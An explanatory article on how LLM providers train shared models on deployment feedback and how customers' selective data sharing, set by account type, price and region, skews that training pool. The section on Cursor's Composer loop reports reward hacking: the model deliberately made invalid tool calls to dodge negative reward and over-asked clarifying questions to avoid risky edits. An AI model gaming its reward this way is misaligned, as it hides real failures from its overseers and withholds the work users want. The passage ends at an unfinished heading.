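# How selective data sharing by customers skews the training of a shared AI model

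## How feedback from real use becomes a model update

The companies that run chatbots and coding assistants collect some of what people type into them, along with ratings and other reactions, and use it to train the next version of the underlying large language model. Only some customers allow this, but all of them receive the same updated model.

The provider is the company that trains and serves the model. A customer is the company, developer or private person who holds an account and decides whether the provider may train on its data. Customers who allow this are sharers, and the rest are non-sharers. Some customers are also deployers, which build the model into their own products, such as a bank with a support assistant on its website. The people who type into the bank's assistant are end users. They have no account with the provider, and the bank decides for them whether to share their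 data, possibly without asking them.

All these people usually get their answers from one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. They share weights in large part because models are so big. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a coding model with 1.04 trillion weights, which take up about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. A provider that kept a private copy for every customer would have to store, update and test each one, and most copies would sit idle between requests. Deployers therefore tend to customise a model with written instructions that precede the user's message, and leave the shared weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning on Composer 2 updated all of its weights. This kind of training doesn't set aside weights for individual customers, so a correction that starts with one customer's complaint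 changes the weights that produce other customers' answers.

### What counts as feedback

Deployment feedback is the part of real use that a provider can turn into training data. Its most familiar form is a rating, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or, in Meta's chatbot, a heart that users can attach to a message. Ratings are easy to classify as positive or negative, but they don't include the user's reason.

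Pairwise choices provide a little more information. ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers to the same question and asks the user to pick one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know their own questions better than hired annotators do, but have no particular reason to choose carefully. They propose drawing the two answers from models of unequal strength and discounting users who pick the stronger model's answer only about half the time. If a provider's customers vary widely, this method can also discount careful users with unusual tastes, because they may pick the stronger model no more often than careless users do.

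People also react to output by using it or changing it. A programmer may accept a suggested line or keep typing, and an office worker may rewrite half of a drafted email. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that such edits are free, and usually of reasonable quality because the person making them needs the result.

The user's next message can also be feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort negative follow-ups into rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to fix it, and asking for missing detail. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the user messages at later turns, most of it negative. Praise was rare and hard to use as a guide. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and on inspection, users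 tended to praise the model for complying with requests it might have refused.

A whole conversation can provide signals that no single message does, such as its length or whether the person came back the next day. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found in *Reading Between the Lines* that conversations with a Google-internal coding assistant averaged about ten turns when the sentiment was negative, compared with about four when it was neutral.

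### Three ways to train on it

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt and a target response, and adjusts the weights to make that response more probable. The target can be a user's edited email, an accepted suggestion or a well-rated answer. For a complaint, a person or a model must first write a better answer. Liu and colleagues used a stronger model that was shown the complaint. Training on the resulting answers helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Misra and colleagues note that a user may improve a draft only partly, in which case fine-tuning on the edit would teach the model to imitate a text that is still far from the best answer.

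Preference tuning places fewer requirements on a user's edit because it needs only two responses and a judgment of which is better. The drafts before and after the edit are the two responses, and the user's decision to make the change implies that theEDITED one is better. Comparison clicks already come in this form. The provider can train a separate reward model to predict these judgments, then tune the main model to score well on it. Alternatively, direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as a reference point. A lone thumbs-up is harder to use with preference tuning because there is no second response to compare.

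In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, the response is scored with a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The provider can use nearly any user reaction that it can turn into a number. For an edit, the number can be a penalty that grows with the amount of text the user changed. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simple example from Tab, the autocomplete feature of the code editor Cursor. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.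 The *p* in this calculation is the acceptance rate among people whose clicks reach the training run, so programmers who are harder to please and whose clicks do not reach it get suggestions based on other people's acceptance rate.

Follow-up messages can also train a model without anyone first reducing them to a score. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take the model's original answer and compute its probability twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. Each token (a word or piece of a word) then gets the score

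$$\log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{conversation, follow-up}) - \log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{conversation}),$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns, given the part of the answer already written. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, receives a full sentence, and objects. With the objection in view the surplus words look less likely, their scores turn negative, and training pushes them down. After training on 14,000 real conversations, the open model Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, and fell on none of the other benchmarks. Under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the hidden preferences of the interacting user. That is good news for users who write back. It leaves open what happens to everyone else.

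### The Composer loop

Cursor has described one such system in unusual detail. (SpaceX now calls the product Grok Build, according to Smith (2026) in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. It keeps the software harness around the model, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Composer is Cursor's agentic model, which reads files, runs commands and changes code by itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes roughly the following cycle.

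1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions.
2. A data pipeline converts the responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights and applies the change. The signal is noisy, so each step needs a large batch.
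4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes live, and the next round of collection starts from it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. It is short because the standard calculation for this kind of reinforcement learning assumes that the responses came from the model now in training, and every update makes the existing data a little stale. Training on stale data also raises the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

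The regression tests are the last check before release. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, CursorBench consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. This keeps the test questions out of the training data and makes them more realistic than public benchmarks. But CursorBench catches regressions on the sort of work Cursor's engineers do, so a version that got worse at maintaining an insurer's forty-year-old COBOL could pass unless another suite covered it.

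Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions at the same time. Composer's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains in things programmers plausibly care about. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error margins. They also do not say which customers the test covered or whether any group of them did worse, which can happen even when the average improves.

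Live feedback adjusts a Composer model that other data has largely formed. Composer 2 started from an open model, Kimi K2.5, which Cursor trained further on code and then with reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. The particular advantage of live feedback is that it comes from real users, who are harder to simulate than a computer.

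The loop also produced two cases of reward hacking, where a model gets a better score without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward on a task it was likely to fail by making a broken call, and it learned to do so deliberately. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. Selective sharing creates the same problem on a larger scale, because examples go missing for reasons related to how they would have turned out, and the model learns from those that remain.

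In the other, subtler hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward function, asking never stopped being advantageous. Editing rates began to drop steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward function.

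Jackson and colleagues draw an optimistic lesson from this. Real users with work to do are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark, and each attempted hack serves as a bug report, as long as, they add, the reward truly captures what users want. The lesson also depends on Cursor being able to collect the reactions of the users who notice the problem. A hack that bothered only customers who don't share data would produce no such report through this channel.

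### Two filters

An interaction must pass two filters before it can influence an update. The first is the customer's permission to share data, given through something like Cursor's privacy settings or a contract clause. The account holder makes this choice, so when a deployer refuses, all its end users are excluded, including any who would have agreed to share.

The provider then needs a signal it can use, but most interactions don't produce one. Nam and colleagues studied 372 developers over about 36,000 turns of conversation and found that they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on only 0.6% of turns. Automated analysis of the wording of their follow-ups found sentiment in about 8%, with negative cases outnumbering positive ones by about seven to one. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with some 20,000 conversations and set aside around 6,000 because the user never replied to the first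 answer. Some of those users presumably got what they wanted, while others may have given up.

User feedback can come disproportionately from a few kinds of conversation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, and that the hearts are concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. People often give them at the end of a conversation. When Meta trained a model to earn more hearts, the most aggressively optimized version earned 28% more, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

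Missing data causes selection bias when the chance of observing something is related to what is being measured. If a coin toss decided which customers shared their data and which conversations drew a reaction, the provider's sample would be smaller but still representative. Suppose a provider wants to know how long its answers should be. Hobbyists share their data and like short answers, while law firms keep theirs private and need long ones. The feedback will favour short answers, and collecting ten times as much of it from hobbyists will only make the provider more confident that short answers are right.

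## Which customers share their data under current terms

As of late 2026, the large providers' terms differ mainly between personal and business accounts. People who sign up for a chatbot usually share their data unless they change a setting, while companies usually don't share theirs unless someone with authority over the account opts in. Some companies can't opt in at all.

OpenAI's terms are typical. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, until they opt out. By default, it does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API, which lets a customer's own software, such as a bank's support assistant, send requests to the model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, only an owner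 of the organisation can opt in. Enterprise customers can't share their inputs and outputs this way, nor can customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store them after answering.

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began training on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns a setting off. It had previously trained on them only if the user turned the setting on, as Wheeler reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as a choice, and existing users did have to pick an option by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. The new terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including their use of the coding agent Claude Code, but not the API or the plans for workplaces, governments and education.

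For those commercial products, Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* rules out training on chats and coding sessions unless the customer opts in or sends in feedback. The main way to opt in is the scheme described in Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*. An administrator joins on behalf of the whole organisation, and Anthropic then receives only its Claude Code sessions. A bank could share its programmers' sessions but not its support assistant's conversations, so the business data Anthropic gets this way is all about coding. Organisations that pay by invoice don't see the option in their settings and have to ask their account executive whether they are eligible.

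GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, switched training on for personal users of its Copilot assistant on 24 April 2026. GitHub may now use their prompts, the suggestions they accept or modify, the code around the cursor, file names and ratings. The Business and Enterprise plans are exempt. Cursor's Privacy Mode keeps a customer's code out of training. Individuals choose whether to turn it on when they create an account, according to Martisiute in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026). Cursor's *Privacy and data* is inconsistent about which companies have Privacy Mode on by default, listing teams in one place and Enterprise teams in another. Zed, a smaller code editor, trains its own model to predict a programmer's next edit. Zed's *Privacy for Business* says that members of a business account lose the sharing options that Free and Pro users have.

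| Provider | Product | Sharing by default | Who can change it | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex, personal accounts | On | The user | Temporary Chats |
| OpenAI | API | Off | An organisation owner, for all projects or selected ones | Enterprise and zero-retention customers |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | On | The user | Conversations that the user deletes |
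| Anthropic | Claude API | Off | An administrator, for Claude Code sessions only | Zero-retention accounts |
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | On since 24 April 2026 | The user | Enterprise-owned repositories |
| GitHub | Copilot Business and Enterprise | Off | Nobody, under the standard agreement | All customers on these plans |
| Cursor | Individual plans | Chosen at sign-up | The user | Users with Privacy Mode on |
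| Cursor | Team plans | Off | Members, unless an administrator locks the setting | Users with Privacy Mode on |
| Zed | Business | Off | An administrator | None named |

### Defaults

A default matters most for people who never open the settings page. When sharing is on by default, their data is included, and only people who cared enough to refuse are left out. When it is off, the provider gets data only from people who had some reason to volunteer it. Because personal and business accounts have opposite defaults, a provider that pools their data combines two groups selected in opposite ways.

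Opposite data-sharing defaults for personal and business accounts can greatly skew the training data. Suppose each type of account produces half of a provider's traffic, and the provider may train on 80% of personal interactions and 5% of business ones. These percentages are invented, but opposite defaults could produce a gap like this. Out of every 100 interactions, the provider may train on 40 personal ones and 2.5 business ones, so personal accounts supply 94% of the training data.

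Changing a default can also change this mix immediately, even if the customers and their preferences stay the same. Before April, GitHub's only data from real Copilot use came from Microsoft employees. GitHub found that training on their interactions raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, and concluded that data from more people would help with a wider range of work. That is plausible, although GitHub gives no figures. The April change added individual subscribers but still left out other companies' staff.

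GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says that users who had already opted out of an older setting that let GitHub collect data for product improvement will stay opted out of training. Some people allow training by mistake, as Martisiute says she did with Cursor. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store and train on code, prompts and actions in the editor when Privacy Mode is off.

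### Price

Companies that pay for an AI service mostly don't share their data, but some paid plans for individuals share data by default. These include Claude Max, Copilot Pro+ and ChatGPT Pro, which costs 200 dollars a month.

Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that researchers selected for an OpenAI programme get a free year of access roughly equivalent to ChatGPT Pro, and that OpenAI won't train on their data. A mathematician who pays for Pro shares data by default, while a colleague in the programme pays nothing and doesn't share. The type of account makes the difference here, and price predicts sharing only because business plans tend to cost more.

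If the programme fills up, it will also remove up to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers from the pool, plus up to four collaborators each. Some of them would probably have refused to share anyway, but the others would have given unusually informative corrections on technical questions.

### Free tokens for shared traffic

OpenAI gives some API customers free usage in exchange for their data. It began the programme in December 2024 and planned to end it on 30 April 2025, but extended it in *Good News! Extended* and promised 30 days' notice before ending it.

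The allowance depends on a customer's usage tier, which rises with spending. Eligible organisations in tiers 3 to 5 get up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Tiers 1 and 2 get a quarter of those amounts. In September 2026 the newest eligible models were GPT-5.6 Sol in the larger group and GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in the smaller group.

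The value of the offer depends on which models the customer uses. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Sol at 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens, and Terra at 2 and 12 dollars. If nine-tenths of a customer's tokens are input, the daily allowance of one million tokens on Sol is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.60 dollars, and the daily allowance of ten million on Terra is worth 9 × 2 + 1 × 12 = 30 dollars. A customer that used up both allowances every day would save about 13,000 dollars a year.

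Few customers will save exactly that. The Sol figure was a promotional price that OpenAI offered until 30 November. The forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less* gives the earlier price as 5 and 30 dollars, at which the daily million tokens would be worth 7.50 dollars. Input that repeats earlier text costs a tenth as much, so getting it free saves less. Luna is far cheaper than Terra, and ten million tokens on it would be worth just 3 dollars.

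A saving of 13,000 dollars could cover most of a two-person start-up's model bill for the year. A company that runs a support assistant for millions of people might spend that much in a day, and would have to weigh the saving against the risk to all its customers' conversations. The offer should therefore attract mostly small developers, and the largest customers often can't accept it anyway.

The rules also affect what participating customers send. An organisation can turn on sharing for selected projects, such as a prototype, and keep its main product private. Only traffic from the shared projects earns free tokens. OpenAI asks organisations not to include sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, so developers who follow the instructions leave out some of their most serious work.

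The offer is worth less to customers who send large requests, because OpenAI bills the whole of any request that would take the day's total past the limit. For example, a customer that has used 975,000 tokens and sends a request of 30,000 pays for all 30,000. The offer also excludes fine-tuned models and tool use.

OpenAI offers two smaller incentives. Customers who share their evaluations, the tests they run on a model's answers, get up to seven free runs a week. Customers who share data from reinforcement fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains a custom version of a model for them, get a discount on using that model. The discount matters less now because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users.

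### Region

Where a customer stores its data can affect whether it shares that data, even when no sharing rule mentions location. OpenAI lets API customers choose a storage region, but for any region outside the United States, they need approval for special controls on the logs that OpenAI keeps to detect abuse. The usual options are zero data retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring. A German insurer that chooses zero data retention to keep its data in Europe also loses the ability to share it. The insurer could instead choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which OpenAI does not list among the exclusions from sharing. But a company that cares enough about storage to go through an approval process seems unlikely to volunteer its data for training.

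Copilot's terms don't exempt Europeans in the same way. For users in the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub cites the development of AI as a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent in advance. These users have a right to object and can use the ordinary opt-out. By default, GitHub therefore trains on data from European programmers with personal Copilot accounts, but not on data from European companies with business plans.

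### Why companies withhold data

Much of what a company enters into a model is confidential, and some of it belongs to other people. OpenAI requires organisations that share data to confirm that they have the appropriate permissions. A hospital that runs an assistant for patients would need the right to pass on what those patients wrote. A law firm might have very little left to share after removing its clients' confidential information.

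Companies also have reason to worry that a provider will collect more data than they meant to share. In July 2026 a security researcher reported that SpaceXAI's coding tool Grok Build (the name did not yet refer to Cursor) was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks needed. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), SpaceXAI promised to delete all the user data it had received. Developers whose code contained passwords or access keys might still have to replace them, because deletion can't undo an exposure. SpaceXAI also said that it never retains code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements.

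A security officer who reads that story has a good reason to ask every provider for zero retention. At OpenAI and Anthropic, this also makes the customer ineligible to share its data for training, so the provider loses that data even if the customer only wanted to limit the damage from a leak.

A company can leave Anthropic's partner programme at any time, but Anthropic keeps the data it has already received for up to two years. This makes joining on a trial basis less attractive, particularly for a company whose code will still be in use two years later.

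Public bodies that buy AI services centrally often keep their data out of training too. OpenAI has an agreement to supply US government agencies from October 2026 to the end of 2028, and it does not train on data from ChatGPT Enterprise. Civil servants who use Enterprise accounts will contribute almost nothing to the training data, however common their tasks are.

### How company work gets in anyway

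The data terms depend on which account is used, regardless of who owns the work. If an engineer's employer pays for ChatGPT Enterprise but the engineer pastes an error message from work into a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on that conversation unless the engineer has opted out, even though the employer doesn't share its data. The same can happen with Claude Code on a personal Pro or Max plan.

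Some employers restrict the use of personal plans. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* normally requires people at Washington State University to use university-managed licences when they use Copilot on university code. A personal plan is allowed only if they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance. The policy depends on people knowing which plan they are logged in to, and the university urges them to check.

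GitHub also excludes enterprise-owned repositories, even when the programmer uses a personal plan. It can do this by looking up who owns a repository, but this check would miss a work script that an employee keeps in a personal repository. A general chatbot provider would find it even harder to tell whether a pasted paragraph came from a novel or a draft merger agreement.

The terms don't show how much company work enters the training data through employees' personal accounts. This work is unlikely to be a fair sample of what companies do, because employees at firms with strict controls or good official tools have less opportunity or reason to use their own accounts. It is also labelled as personal use, so a provider that sorted its data by account type would undercount the business work it already has.

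If someone who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's commercial terms make a similar exception for material that users submit as feedback, so an employee's click can release a conversation that would otherwise be excluded by default. Since people rate so few answers, the data these customers share comes mainly from the occasional conversation that pleased or annoyed someone enough to click. At businesses that use Zed, members can't send feedback through ratings unless an administrator allows it.

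## How sharers differ from other customers

Sorting customers by account type skews a model only if customers with different account types use it differently or want different things from it. Providers publish a fair amount about how customers use their models, so the evidence on use comes from AI customers. Much less is public about who the sharers are and what they prefer, and most of the evidence on this comes by analogy from medicine, advertising and bargaining games.

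### Customers

Medical researchers often need patients' permission to use their records, and have long worried that patients who give it are unusual. Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies of this in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*. Patients who agreed differed from those who refused in characteristics such as age, sex, education, income and health, but the direction and size of the differences varied between studies. An AI provider could infer that its sharers probably differ from its non-sharers, but not which group is older, richer or harder to please.

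The way researchers ask for permission can greatly change how many people share their data, and it also affects who shares. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data* (de Man et al., 2023) reviewed 15 studies. When patients had to opt in, 84% did so on average, but in the one study that tried both methods, the consent rate was 21% with opt-in and 95.6% with opt-out. Opt-in also produced more bias, as the patients who opted in were more often men and tended to have more education and higher incomes.

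A low sharing rate makes any difference between the two groups more harmful. If a fraction *r* of a group shares, then for anything that can be averaged,

$$\text{sharers' average} - \text{group average} = (1 - r)\,(\text{sharers' average} - \text{non-sharers' average}).$$

Suppose 60% of sharers prefer short answers but only 40% of non-sharers do. If 95.6% of customers share, the sharers' data overstates the proportion of all customers who prefer short answers by 0.9 percentage points. If 21% share, it overstates it by 15.8 points. The difference between sharers and non-sharers may also change with the sharing rate, because when almost everyone shares, the few who refuse could be very unusual.

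Most personal AI accounts share data unless the user opts out, while most business accounts share it only if the business opts in. Personal sharers are therefore probably more typical of personal users than sharing businesses are of businesses. The medical analogy is weaker for businesses because a patient decides about their own records, while an administrator decides for a whole company, mostly on legal and commercial grounds. An administrator who is very cautious about sharing doesn't necessarily have unusual staff.

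Online advertising provides another analogy. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz studied travel websites before and after Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, began requiring sites to ask for consent in 2018. A company collecting data from these sites could no longer observe about 12.5% of consumers. Those who remained became about 8% more trackable, meaning the company could recognise the same person over a longer period, and advertisers valued them more on average.

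Aridor and colleagues think that many of the people who disappeared had previously protected themselves by deleting cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. Each deletion made the same person look like a new visitor, which made behaviour harder to predict from the data. Once these people could refuse tracking, they dropped out, and the remaining visitors became easier to predict. The same effect could mislead an AI provider. If its most guarded customers left the training pool, its predictions of what users will accept might become more accurate on the remaining data but less accurate for its customers as a whole.

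*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, aimed at people who send feedback. The respondents were mostly young men, perhaps partly because the survey recruited on developer forums.

### Uses

Anthropic's Economic Index is a recurring study of what people do with Claude, based on automated classification of their conversations. It compares use of Claude.ai, the consumer chat product, with use of the API. The two have opposite data-sharing defaults, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how sharers' uses differ from non-sharers'. The index measures AI customers directly, but it sorts them by product, not by whether they share data.

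In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that API use was considerably more concentrated on a few tasks. Two comparisons come from the September 2025 edition. Anthropic reported how much of the work was automated, meaning that people handed Claude a task with little further input, and eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* (2025) gave the shares for coding.

| Share of use | Claude.ai | API | Edition | Source |
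|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 19% | 33% | March 2026 | Anthropic |
| Coding | 36% | about 44% | September 2025 | eWeek |
| Automated tasks | about 50% | 77% | September 2025 | Anthropic |

The 77% figure is probably too high now. Automation still dominated API traffic in Anthropic's January 2026 edition, but its share fell sharply between November and February. The coding gap has probably widened. From August 2025 to February 2026, coding's share of use rose by 14% on the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai, as programmers moved from pasting code into a chat window to using Claude Code.

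Even differences of this size can distort a training pool. In the earlier invented example, the provider's traffic is half personal and half business, but its training data is 94% personal. At the 2025 automation rates, about 64% of all use would be automated, but only 52% of the data available for training would be. The provider would be preparing its model for more conversation and less unattended work than its customers want. This assumes that sharers are typical of their account type, which can't be tested with the Economic Index.

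Some business uses would hardly appear in the pool. For example, API customers often use Claude to answer questions about bills and payments. Two other uses at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February. One is sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and the other is automated trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments. A personal subscriber might also draft a cold email but would probably read it before sending it, while a badly judged email sent through the API could reach thousands of people before anyone objected.

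Personal accounts contain far more conversations about private life. In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal, up from 35% in November. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% over the same period, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. In the most recent edition, Anthropic (2026) also counted conversations with its office-work agent Cowork and found that about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The personal share was lower in Claude Code and on the API.

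At weekends, people use Claude Code less for server architecture, debugging and data storage, and more for games, designing AI agents and quantitative trading. This could matter for a provider that updates its model very often, because a five-hour training cycle like Cursor's would draw on a different mix of work on a Sunday than on a Tuesday.

The pool also changes as new people sign up. Personal use made up 38% of conversations among people who had joined Claude a year earlier and 44% among the newest users. The tasks with the most experienced users included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up. The least experienced users were more likely to want haikus, sports scores or ideas for party food. When sharing is on by default, an increase in new users shifts the training data toward casual requests, even if no existing customer changes a setting. Some of this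 difference may come from casual users quitting within the year, leaving mostly committed users among the older accounts.

People also leave different amounts of feedback depending on how they work. Anthropic found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but the median Claude Code session producing one contained a single human prompt. A training method that learns from follow-up messages would have up to a dozen to use from the first and none from the second. So even if both kinds of customers shared at the same rate, the provider would learn more about the tastes of people who go back and forth with the model.

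The product comparison only roughly separates sharers from non-sharers. Claude Code makes up a large part of the API traffic in the March edition, and some of it may come from personal subscribers who share by default. Some people with personal accounts have also turned sharing off. The comparison is good evidence that the two groups do different work, but the percentages are approximate.

### The missing opt-outs in ChatGPT's statistics

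OpenAI's published statistics on ChatGPT use can't be used to compare people who share their data with people who have the same kind of account and refuse, because they leave out those who refuse. OpenAI's Signals dataset contains 1.8 million conversations, drawn at random from each month from July 2024 to December 2025, and excludes anyone who opted out of training. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), the best-known study of ChatGPT, also excluded them.

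According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises that study, users ask for information or advice in 49% of messages and ask the model to do something, such as draft a text or write a program, in 40%. These figures describe consumers who share their data. If people opt out because they use ChatGPT for confidential work, they may well ask it to do things more often. Suppose that 10% of consumer messages come from people who opted out, and that they ask the model to do something in 60% of those messages. The share for all consumers would then be 42% rather than the published 40%.

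A difference of two points wouldn't change the overall picture of how people use ChatGPT, but a difference that small could matter for a rarer use. If 1% of sharers' messages and 10% of other customers' messages concerned legal disputes, the true figure would be 1.9%, nearly double the published one. OpenAI has a good privacy reason not to analyse conversations that people have asked it to leave out of training. As a result, these statistics can tell outsiders about the consumer training pool, but not whether it is representative.

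Public collections of conversations skew toward more casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Contributors to these collections volunteered in some way, so they are a closer analogy to sharers than patients are. But they usually chose to publish a conversation or take part in a research project, which is a different decision from leaving a training setting on.

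### Values

Two customers can use a model for the same task and still want different answers. The nearest evidence on this comes from a series of experiments at Washington University in St. Louis on how people behave when they know an AI will learn from them. The participants played a game for small sums of money and weren't customers of an AI provider, so this is an analogy too. But the experiments separate two effects that are hard to tell apart in real use: whether people who agree to share differ from those who don't, and whether the same people behave differently once they know they are sharing.

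The game is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who only cared about money would accept even one dollar out of ten, but many people would rather lose the dollar than let the other player keep nine.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people online to accept or reject proposals for splitting 10 dollars. Each played 24 rounds, half with another person as the proposer and half with an AI. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more of the unfair offers (1 to 3 dollars) than the others did, but the two groups did not differ on offers of 4 to 6 dollars.

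Participants might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, so a second experiment with 339 people added a group who were told that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people training an AI for themselves, and more often than the people who weren't told about any training. Calculated from the published test statistics, the gap in accepting unfair offers was roughly 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment (a small-to-medium effect) and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second (a medium effect).

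Being principled cost the participants little. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a 3-dollar offer cost them at most 15 cents. The people training the AI also saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder, and some may have behaved more fairly because they felt watched. A company deciding whether to correct a model's mistake has more at stake and sees no such picture.

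In five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, again found that people gave up money to teach an AI to make fair offers. When participants came back and were told that their choices would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI the first time still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. The researchers interpret this as a habit. If the same thing happens with chatbots, someone who turns sharing off after a few months might still behave differently from someone who never shared.

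It is less clear why people do this. Kool cautions in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that participants may not have been thinking about the future at all, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The three experiments in *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* tested that tendency against a more calculating strategy of accepting unfair offers to earn more both now and later, and participants rejected the offers.

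*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) is the most relevant study for data sharing because it let people decide whether to take part in training. Its first experiment varied whether participants could opt in and whether they could read about how their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most of them didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, a detailed explanation and a brief one led to similar reading times and changes in behaviour.

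In this game, agreeing to share made little difference by itself, and the unusual data came from people who read the explanation. Treiman and colleagues conclude that informing people changes the training data only when they engage with the information. But participants chose whether to read the explanation, and people who care about fairness may be more likely to read about how an AI will use their choices. If so, part of the difference between readers and non-readers existed before they had the chance to read it.

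Most people who leave sharing on in their personal accounts have probably not read much about it, so their behaviour should be close to normal, which is fairly good for a provider that trains on those accounts. The minority who have read about it may give feedback based on how they think AI should behave in general. Someone like that could enjoy a cruel joke and still give it a thumbs-down, because they don't want the model to tell it to others. That rating is useful to a provider that wants a model people approve of, but misleading if the provider wants to predict which joke the same person would choose in private.

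In a company, the administrator who reads the terms is often not the person who types the prompts. An engineer may not know that their employer has joined a sharing programme, and would then behave like the uninformed participants in the game. Any difference in values between sharing and non-sharing companies would have to come mainly from characteristics of the companies themselves, such as industry, size or attitude to risk. None of these studies compares the preferences of businesses that share with those of businesses that don't, so the size of any difference is unknown.

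### Compared with paid raters

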